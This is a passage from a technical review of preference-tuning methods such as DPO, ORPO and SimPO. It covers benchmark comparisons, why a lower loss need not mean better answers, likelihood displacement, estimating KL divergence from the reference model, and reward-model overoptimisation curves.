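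These preparations had a large effect on the results. In its original one-stage form, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% for DPO. When ORPO's preference term followed a separate supervised stage, as in DPO, its win rate rose to 24.1%. The gap of almost 9 points between the two losses had therefore come from the order of training. On a summarisation task, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0.

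The table gives win rates after tuning. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o judged 500 of them for each method. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback answered Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Method | Kind of loss | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
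| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other, and the standard error of each figure is about 1.3 points. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise methods are within 2.5 points of each other, and their confidence intervals extend nearly 2 points either way. Most differences that papers have claimed between DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are no larger than these gaps.

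One difference that holds up is between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The same was true for Mistral 7B on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. If the grouping were irrelevant, a perfect separation would have a probability of 1 in 70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The result also held when the researchers averaged each method's three best settings on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the evidence was mixed.

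Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by continuing to shift scores on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. They expect this to matter only for moderately difficult tasks, which would explain the summarization results. This is plausible, though it is hard to tell which tasks are moderately difficult before seeing the results.

A fair comparison should also account for how far each method moved the policy, since a method may win only because its settings allowed more movement. Researchers usually plot quality against KL divergence for every run and compare the methods at equal divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this for the 8-billion-parameter model. The pairwise methods reached higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of best scores.

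Ahrabian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the methods' best settings using a different model, Phi-3 Medium, and a search that took about 86,000 GPU hours. They trained on one set of safety and helpfulness data and tested on another. At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO had average rewards within 0.05 of each other. SimPO's answer scored higher than DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lower on 47.5%. The policies differed more in their KL divergence from the reference model, which was 55.0 for DPO, compared with about 41 for LN-DPO and 44 for SimPO. LN-DPO and SimPO, which average over tokens, therefore earned about the same reward as DPO while staying closer to the reference model, and they wrote shorter answers.

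The gap widened away from the best settings. At each method's 75th-percentile setting, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3% of prompts. Few developers can run a search of that size, so for them the choice of method may matter more than the best-case results suggest. Pan and colleagues used a shorter search for DPO and SimPO. They fixed the learning rate while searching for β (and γ), then fixed those and searched for the learning rate. With six values of β and four learning rates, this takes about ten runs instead of 24, but it can miss a good combination if the best β depends on the learning rate.

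The evidence is least settled for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues tuned the supervised version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback for one epoch and measured 53.5% on GSM8K for KTO, 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO. The 13.5-point gap between KTO and DPO is too large to be sampling noise. The learning rate probably didn't favour KTO, because they generally used DPO's default for every method. But changing KTO's β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its score by 8.5 points, so one setting can make a large difference, and the comparison has only one result each for DPO and ORPO. The ORPO result used λ = 0.1, whereas one-stage ORPO did best with λ = 1 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' search. That search covered eight methods but not KTO, so KTO's advantage over DPO has not been tested in the same way.

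## Does a lower loss mean better answers?

A lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the training data contain one comparison, in which a judge preferred A to B. Tuning produces a policy with probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. The margin is log(0.10/0.30) − log(0.01/0.30) = 2.30, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, and reward accuracy is 100%. But the policy writes A only a third as often as the reference model did, and 89% of the time it writes C, which the judge never compared with A or B.

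Whether this is an improvement depends on C. The table gives win rates against the reference model, assuming the judge always picks the better answer and counts identical answers as half a win.

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss | Win rate if C is worst | Win rate if C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Tuned policy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.585 | 27% | 76% |
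| Cautious policy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.616 | 56% | 56% |

The cautious policy only moves probability from B to A. It has a higher loss than the tuned policy, but it beats the reference model however good or bad C is.

Better evaluation pairs would reveal the problem. If C is the worst answer, adding "A beats C" and "B beats C" to the held-out set would raise the tuned policy's average loss to 0.767, which is higher than at the start. Adding such pairs is easy when there are only three possible answers, but a real prompt has far too many to label, and the policy can drift towards unlabelled ones.

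### What a low loss guarantees

A low loss does put a floor under reward accuracy. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a standard result about logistic loss to DPO. Call the gap between a policy's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach the excess loss. Then reward accuracy, with half credit for ties, falls short of its best possible value by at most

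√(2 × excess loss).

With an excess loss of 0.02, accuracy can be up to 20 percentage points below the best possible, and with an excess of 0.005, up to 10. If judges split 75 to 25 on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.562 and the best accuracy is 75%, so a loss of 0.582 guarantees an accuracy of only 55%. The actual accuracy will usually be much higher. The guarantee covers new pairs only if they come from the same source as the data. Wills and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish that the policy writes better answers, because both answers in a pair can become less probable while their ratio improves.

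Training may also be unable to remove some of the excess. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if judges choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, they must choose A over C 78% of the time. If the real figure is 65%, no DPO policy can match all three preferences, even though all three fit the ranking A, then B, then C. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model doesn't help. A loss curve that levels off may therefore reflect the judges' preferences rather than a problem with training.

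### The argument for win rate

If the loss is the wrong measure of quality, is there a right one? Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data alone can justify only one kind of evaluation, the win rate. They impose two conditions on any score for a model:

- Take one prompt, a model that always gives the same answer and an opponent that does too. The score must then rise with the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer. Call this rising function h.
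- The score of a mixture must be the weighted average of the scores of its parts. This applies to mixtures of models, of prompts and of opponents.

Any model is a mixture of models that always give the same answer, so its score must be the average of h(preference probability) over the prompts, its own answers and the opponent's answers. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this average is the ordinary win rate.

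The DPO loss does not meet the averaging condition because it is computed on a fixed set of answers. In the opening example, the loss depends only on answers A and B, although the tuned policy generates A or B only 11% of the time. Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy have the same flaw.

The proof is sound, but its conditions exclude some things people care about. Because win rate is an average, a policy that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times loses at most 0.1 percentage points for it. A developer may reasonably want a score that penalises rare dangerous answers more heavily. The proof also covers only evidence from preferences, so it doesn't show that win rate is better than checking whether a maths answer is correct.

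Win rate can be computed in more than one way, and the choice of h, the function applied to each prompt's win probability before averaging, can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model wins 60% of the time on every prompt, and another wins 99% of the time on half of the prompts and 15% on the rest. The first has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57%. If h is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the second ranks higher, with 1.43 against 0.41. The result can also depend on the opponent. If preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a model that always writes A beats one that always writes B but loses to one that always writes C.

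### The same optimum, but a different slope

Zhang and Ranganath say an objective has win-rate correspondence if any improvement in it also improves the win rate. A weaker property, win-rate consistency, requires only that the win rate is highest when the objective reaches its best possible value.

DPO comes close to having the weaker property. Under the Bradley–Terry model, average reward is, up to a constant, a form of win rate with h as the log-odds. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective of average reward minus a KL penalty, which is therefore a regularised win-rate objective with the same optimum as DPO. But the two objectives can slope differently away from that optimum, and real runs stop well short of it, so a step that lowers the DPO loss can also lower the win rate.

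Fresh answers don't fully solve this. Zhang and Ranganath consider an idealised version of DPO that always compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference model and knows the judge's exact preferences. The judge prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the reference model has probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and β is 1. They compare two policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence |
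|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Q | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

P has the lower loss, but Q wins slightly more often and stays slightly closer to the reference model, so the loss isn't simply a tradeoff between win rate and distance. This happens because σ(βΔ) equals the judge's true preference probability only at the optimum. Elsewhere, the loss measures how well the policy matches those probabilities rather than how often its answers win.

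The gap can be much larger. With the same judge and reference model, a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for A, B and C has a loss of 0.69 and a win rate of 51%, while one with 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199 has a loss of 0.86 and a win rate of 78%. The second policy has a high loss because it almost never writes B, which implies a far stronger preference for C over B than any judge has. (The paper prints these two win rates as if they were the losses.)

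These examples prove that the loss can be misleading, but not that it often is. Correspondence is a very strict standard, since a single exception among all possible policies violates it. The systematic sweeps discussed later examine empirically how often choosing a run by its loss leads to the wrong choice.

### When the loss is the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath also tested methods that optimise the win rate directly. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two preference data sets. The same judge model relabelled the pairs and computed the final win rates, so disagreement between labels and evaluation could not explain the results.

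Apart from its KL penalty, reinforcement learning from human feedback has win-rate correspondence, so it should have done well, but it fell substantially short of the performance predicted from its optimum. DPO matched its predicted performance when β was large but not when β was small. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which has the lowest theoretical ceiling, came close to its predicted performance.

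The researchers then tested 72 combinations of h, β and the source of the preference probabilities. No choice was consistently best. Even giving the training algorithm the judge's exact preferences didn't reliably help. In 19 cases, the tuned model won less than half the time against the model it started from, although training aimed to raise that win rate.

Training loss predicted the win rate (p = 0.00008), but none of the three design choices had a statistically significant association with the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that success in optimisation matters more than the choice of objective. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. If the test covered all 72 runs, that p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.45. The lack of significance also doesn't show that the design choices have no effect.

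In these runs, the loss was an estimate of the negative win rate plus a KL penalty, computed on answers that the policy had just written. Because this loss measures the quality of the policy's own answers, it makes sense that a lower value goes with better answers. The finding doesn't show that the same is true of the DPO loss, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead.

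### Why tuning seldom corrects a wrong ranking

Preference-tuned models often fail to give preferred answers higher probabilities than rejected ones, although many researchers in 2024 assumed that tuning taught them to do so. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tested well-known open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and a DPO version of Zephyr. Most had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference data sets. On AlpacaFarm, four tuned models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% when each log-probability was divided by the answer's length. Scores can fall below 50% without this adjustment because preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer answers have lower probabilities.

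These scores were far below what DPO should reach in theory. At the optimum, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are the reference model's odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of judges who prefer the chosen answer. If α is 75% and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 3^10, or about 59,000, which is enough to correct any pair where the reference model favors the rejected answer by less than 11 in log-probability. The researchers used this formula to calculate ideal accuracies for the four models, with medians of 93% to 99% over a range of β.

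Training stops long before that point. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is higher than the preferred answer's by c. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the margin Δ exceeds c, so the pair's loss must fall below −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.371 for a gap of 8, as in the invented pair from earlier, and 0.007 for a gap of 50. When a pair with a gap of 50 nears its threshold, its weight in the gradient, σ(−βΔ), has fallen from ½ at the start to about 0.007, so DPO has almost stopped training on the pair before its ranking changes.

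To measure how often rankings change, the researchers trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF. At its lowest validation loss, Pythia 2.8B correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Low ranking accuracy doesn't mean that DPO failed, because a model can improve a great deal while writing neither of the answers in a given pair. The paper doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. The changes in ranking accuracy and win rate over a single epoch are more revealing. Both rose early on, while the weights were still close to those of the reference model. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising and validation loss kept falling, but the win rate fell. Because validation loss was still falling, this wasn't ordinary overfitting, and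 stopping at the lowest validation loss would have selected a worse model than stopping earlier. The result comes from one small model, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers to prompts from the training set, but it is direct evidence that the win rate can fall while loss and ranking accuracy improve.

A second experiment multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the factor was large and the policy stayed close to its starting point. Both experiments suggest that the loss is a better guide to answer quality early in a training run than late.

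### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

The opening example is an extreme case of a common pattern in which the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers both fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability shifts to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

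Researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers to rule out complicated explanations. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to prefer "No" to "Never". On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

This happens because a language model scores each token by taking the product of the token's vector and the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. In a simplified example with one dimension, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The direction is then −1 − (−2) = +1, and each unit of movement changes the score of "Never" by −2, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", so the loss falls, but the score of "Yes" rises relative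 to both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the subtraction still removes whatever the two answers have in common.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal representations to score how similar the chosen and rejected answers in each pair were. They then trained on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in this score. The more similar the two answers were, the more the chosen answer's probability fell, and for the least similar pairs it rose. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the effect.

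Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but the models refused less often as the loss fell. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on test prompts were similar. The training data labelled refusals as better than other answers, but for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so the pairs were very similar. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers also raised them, but by less.

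Later work has added several explanations:

- **Interference between pairs.** *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair raised the chosen answer's probability, along with those of answers similar in meaning. With many pairs, updates for one pair also changed related answers in others, which could push chosen answers down.
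- **Pushing down answers that are already improbable.** *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured where the probability went in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while the model's most probable output gained 5.85. At β = 0.1, a pair with that margin would have a loss of just 0.21. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this squeezing effect to directions in which the loss surface curves steeply.
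- **A penalty with a gap in it.** Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same DPO loss results whether the KL penalty covers every possible answer or only those in the data. In the second case, the penalty on an answer is smallest when its probability is 1/e, or 37%, of its original value. If some unseen answer has a reward at least as high, the optimum cuts both answers in the pair to 37% or less. The tuned policy in the opening example did this, with A at 33% and B at 3%.

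These explanations are mostly compatible. Similarity helps identify which pairs cause the problem, squeezing describes where the probability goes, and the gap in the penalty explains why the objective permits it.

None of them implies that displacement always hurts. Razin and colleagues think it is often benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO has a good record. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, offer a reason. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but the biggest drop within an answer was typically around 10. A few unusual tokens can therefore make a chosen answer far less probable, even though most of its tokens remain about as likely as before. Displacement is riskier in tasks such as maths and reasoning, where there are few other correct answers to gain the probability that one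 correct answer loses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at these tasks.

### Do the remedies help?

Preventing displacement is easier than showing that doing so improves the answers. Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, replaces the fixed β with one that rises as an answer's probability falls. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a summarisation data set and used GPT-4 to compare the tuned model's summaries with the untuned model's.

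| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO clearly damaged the model after the first epoch. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in that epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage but never did much better than a tie with the untuned model, although the researchers had used settings chosen for DPO.

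Im and colleagues add a penalty to keep the combined probability of the two answers close to its original value. The penalty is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the new total to the old one, using probabilities adjusted for length. In the opening example, the tuned policy cut the total from 0.6 to 0.11, so its penalty would be 2.9 times the penalty's coefficient, ignoring the length adjustment. The cautious policy's penalty would be zero. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Their version of DPO also averages over tokens, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

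Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers is a simpler remedy. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a run with this loss kept the chosen reward between −0.072 and +0.052 while the rejected reward fell to −14.2. The chosen answers kept their probability, but almost all of the margin still came from lowering the probability of rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead weakens the gradient on rejected answers once they are very improbable.

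The chosen reward is worth plotting separately from the margin. A steep fall in the chosen reward is a reason to read some of the policy's answers, but not enough reason to discard the run.

### Worse validation loss, better ratings

Answers can also improve while the loss gets worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports an early example from OpenAI's InstructGPT models. During the supervised stage, before any preference tuning, validation loss began to rise after one epoch. The researchers trained for 16 epochs anyway, because more training raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They chose the final supervised model by its reward score.

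That loss measures how well a model predicts example answers, so this result is not direct evidence about DPO. *Zephyr* (2023) reported something similar for DPO. After one epoch, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, which the researchers took as a sign of strong overfitting. Yet their best model was trained with DPO for three epochs. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and won 90.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.00 and 86.1% for a model with one epoch of DPO.

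Zephyr's poor final validation loss also suggests overfitting, though perfect training accuracy alone doesn't show that validation loss worsened. The benefit of longer DPO training depended on the supervised stage, and when that stage had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

Part of the reason an overfitted model can give better answers in the supervised stage may be that the policy with the lowest loss isn't the best one. Zhang and Ranganath work out the win rate of a model that perfectly fits the preferred answers in pairs drawn from the reference model. If C is the worst answer in the opening example, that model writes A 51% of the time and wins 65% of comparisons with the reference model. A model that always wrote A would win 85%. An overfitted model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, which may bring it closer to always giving its best answer.

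*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) offers a different explanation. The model's accuracy on maths and coding problems rose until about the fifth epoch of supervised training. The researchers suggest that some overfitting helps because a model is trained to continue text it didn't write, but when answering it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

Other results support using the supervised validation loss to predict performance. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the loss on a set of coding problems was 0.409, 0.389, 0.444 and 0.501 after one, two, three and five epochs. The model trained for two epochs, which had the lowest loss, was also among the best at solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that extra supervised epochs improved a model's immediate scores but reduced its gains from later reinforcement learning. A rising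 validation loss predicted that reduction.

The studies may conflict because they measured different things. InstructGPT's ratings measured the quality of individual answers, while success in 100 attempts and gains from reinforcement learning both depend on the variety of answers a model can produce. Overfitting could improve typical answers while reducing their variety, and a worse validation loss would then be a sign of the reduced variety.

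### The best case for the loss

The strongest argument for tracking the DPO loss is that it takes less time and computation to measure than a win rate. Scoring a preference pair takes one pass through the model for each answer, because the software can process all the tokens at once. Generating a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes, one after another, and then a judge has to read it. A developer can therefore compute validation loss every few hundred steps but may have the resources to measure a win rate at only a few checkpoints.

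The loss is also less noisy than a win rate. A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, before counting any errors by the judge. Validation loss on a fixed set of pairs involves no random sampling of answers, so small changes are easier to detect, even if they are harder to interpret.

It is most useful for finding runs that have gone wrong:

| What the curves show | Likely problem |
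|---|---|
| Loss stays at exactly 0.693 and every margin at zero | The policy isn't updating |
| Training loss falls, but validation loss rises and reward accuracy drops below 50% | One data set may have its chosen and rejected answers swapped |
| Loss jumps suddenly or becomes undefined | Training is unstable, often because the learning rate is too high |
| Validation loss rises while training loss falls, and reward accuracy also drops | The policy is memorising the training pairs |

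Reward accuracy is an important check in these cases because a good model can also have a validation loss above 0.693, as Zephyr did.

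## What does distance from the reference model show?

KL divergence depends on the answers that the policy itself writes, so it can reveal changes that the preference pairs miss. For one prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. The figure for a model is an average over many prompts.

Here is the calculation for the tuned policy in the earlier three-answer example:

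| Answer | Reference model | Tuned policy | Log-ratio | Policy probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 | −0.110 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 | −0.034 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.712 |

The total is 0.568 nats. The policy has almost stopped writing B, but this barely affects the total because each log-ratio is weighted by how often the policy writes that answer. The cautious policy, which only moved probability from B to A, has a divergence of 0.146 nats.

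### The two directions

Swapping the two models gives KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's answers. It is 1.03 for the tuned policy and 0.176 for the cautious one. A policy that always wrote A would have a KL(π ‖ π_ref) of 1.20 but an infinite KL(π_ref ‖ π), because it gives no probability to answers that the reference model often writes. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is therefore more sensitive to answers that the policy writes much less often than the reference model, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) to those it writes much more often. The penalty in the derivation of DPO uses KL(π ‖ π_ref).

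Papers name the directions of KL divergence inconsistently, so only the formula reliably identifies which one is meant. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses "forward KL" for KL(π_ref ‖ π). *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses "forward" and "reverse" for distances from the optimal policy rather than from the reference model.

If the reference model was trained on the chosen answers, those answers resemble its own samples, so the average chosen reward divided by −β is a rough estimate of KL(π_ref ‖ π) that takes little compute. Rafailov and colleagues pointed this out in their 2024 overoptimisation paper. Some fall in the chosen reward is therefore expected as the model moves away from the reference, and in their runs the win rate rose at first as the chosen reward fell.

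### Estimating KL from samples

Researchers can't sum over every answer a language model might write, so they estimate its distance from the reference model by sampling answers from the policy and averaging log π(y) − log π_ref(y). The samples must come from the policy's full distribution. Sampling at a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely, which changes the mix of answers and biases the estimate.

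An average log-ratio over a few answers can be negative even though the true divergence can't, because 11% of the tuned policy's answers have a negative log-ratio. This happens most easily near the reference model. For small changes, if the log-ratio has standard deviation s, the divergence (KL) is about s²/2, and the standard error with M answers is s/√M. An estimate two standard errors above zero therefore requires about 8/KL answers, which is 16 at a divergence of 0.5 and 1,600 at 0.005.

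Published figures also differ in their units, with some given per token and others per answer. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so for answers of H tokens, the per-answer divergence is H times the average per-token divergence, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. The 0.814 per token in Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback run at β = 0.01 would be about 244 nats for a 300-token answer. Two policies that both diverge by 0.1 per token have per-answer divergences of 20 and 40 if one writes 200-token answers and the other writes 400-token answers.

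Some ways of computing a per-token figure don't give a KL divergence. Suppose the reference model generates a 10-token answer half the time and a 100-token answer half the time, and the policy generates the long one 75% of the time. The per-answer divergence is 0.131. Dividing each log-ratio by its own answer's length before averaging gives −0.014, and more samples won't correct the negative value. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens avoids the problem.

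### Better estimators

Many training libraries use an estimator that the researcher John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The average of π_ref(y)/π(y) over the policy's answers is 1, so the addition doesn't change the expected result, and the sum can never be negative. Here is what one sampled answer from the tuned policy contributes:

| Sampled answer | Chance | Plain log-ratio | Schulman's version |
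|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −1.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 1% | −3.40 | 25.60 |
| C | 89% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.70 | 2.52 |

Almost half of the second average comes from answer B, which the policy writes once in 100 attempts. A batch of 50 answers misses B about 60% of the time, and the estimate is then usually much too low. For the cautious policy, Schulman's version is better, with a standard deviation of 0.26 compared with 0.48. It works well for policies that have barely moved from the reference model but can fail badly for those that have moved far.

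Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in a real model. They used DPO to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews, then estimated its divergence on 512 prompts. With one answer per prompt, the plain average gave estimates with a mean of 6.76 and a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 6.28 and 2.54 for Schulman's version. Amini and colleagues attribute the lower mean to numerical instability, but missing a few rare answers would also lower it.

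At each position in a sampled answer, both models produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but the plain method uses only the probability of the token that the policy picked. Amini and colleagues' own estimator calculates the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and adds these up along the answer. Every term is zero or more, so the estimate can't be negative. Its standard deviation was 0.11, which is about as good as doubling the number of samples, and it takes little extra computation.

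A better estimator can also improve training when the KL penalty is part of the objective. Amini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 18 models with each estimator. The new estimator produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence. The models were small and the task was easy, but there is little reason to prefer the plain average when the full next-token distributions are available.

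### Plotting quality against distance

Plotting each checkpoint's answer quality against its KL divergence from the reference model lets us compare runs whose losses can't be compared, because neither measurement uses β or the loss formula. If one method reaches higher quality at every distance, its points form the plot's upper boundary, or frontier.

In the original DPO paper's film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target divergence from 3 to 12 nats for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored each run every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, even compared with a version of PPO that trained on the true reward. An inaccurate reward model can't explain the gap with that version, so PPO must have optimised less efficiently, at least with the settings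 they tried.

Generating film reviews became a common test of the trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference model. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a better frontier than DPO's on this task. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) plots many objectives at six values of β and treats the top left corner of the plot, where reward is perfect and divergence is minimal, as the ideal.

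No method can reach that corner, because improvement has a minimum price. If A is the only good answer in the three-answer example, a policy that writes it 90% of the time instead of 30% has a divergence of at least

0.9 · log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.7) = 0.79.

The divergence is smallest, at 0.79, when the proportions of B and C stay unchanged. Any divergence above that comes from changes the improvement didn't need. The plot can't show whether those changes do any harm.

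### How quality rises and falls

Quality often peaks at some distance from the reference model and then declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

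They optimised either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, levelled off and often fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

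With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

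To find its peak, set the slope to zero:

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1).

The gain at the peak is b·d. The position of the peak is very sensitive to a/b. If a/b is 2.5, quality peaks at a divergence of 20.1 nats, and if it is 2, at 7.4. Estimates of the best distance are therefore fragile. Fortunately, the curve is fairly flat around the peak:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
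|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% |
| half | 95% |
| equal | 100% |
| twice | 92% |
| four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

By this formula, stopping at half the best distance gives a better result than going to twice that distance, and large overshoots are much worse than large undershoots.

Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores, but a KL penalty did not. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not change the gold score at that distance, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels, would add b·d·log k to the gain, if a and b stayed the same and the distances d added up.

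### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The rise and fall in win rate mentioned earlier also occurs with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method with a hinge-shaped loss. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on 256 held-out prompts. Win rate rose and then fell with all three methods, and runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of an epoch. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

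Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, so the data don't distinguish between it and Gao's logarithmic form. The two differ when extrapolated. Under the quadratic in d, the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence where the win rate peaks, compared with 7.4 times under the logarithmic form.

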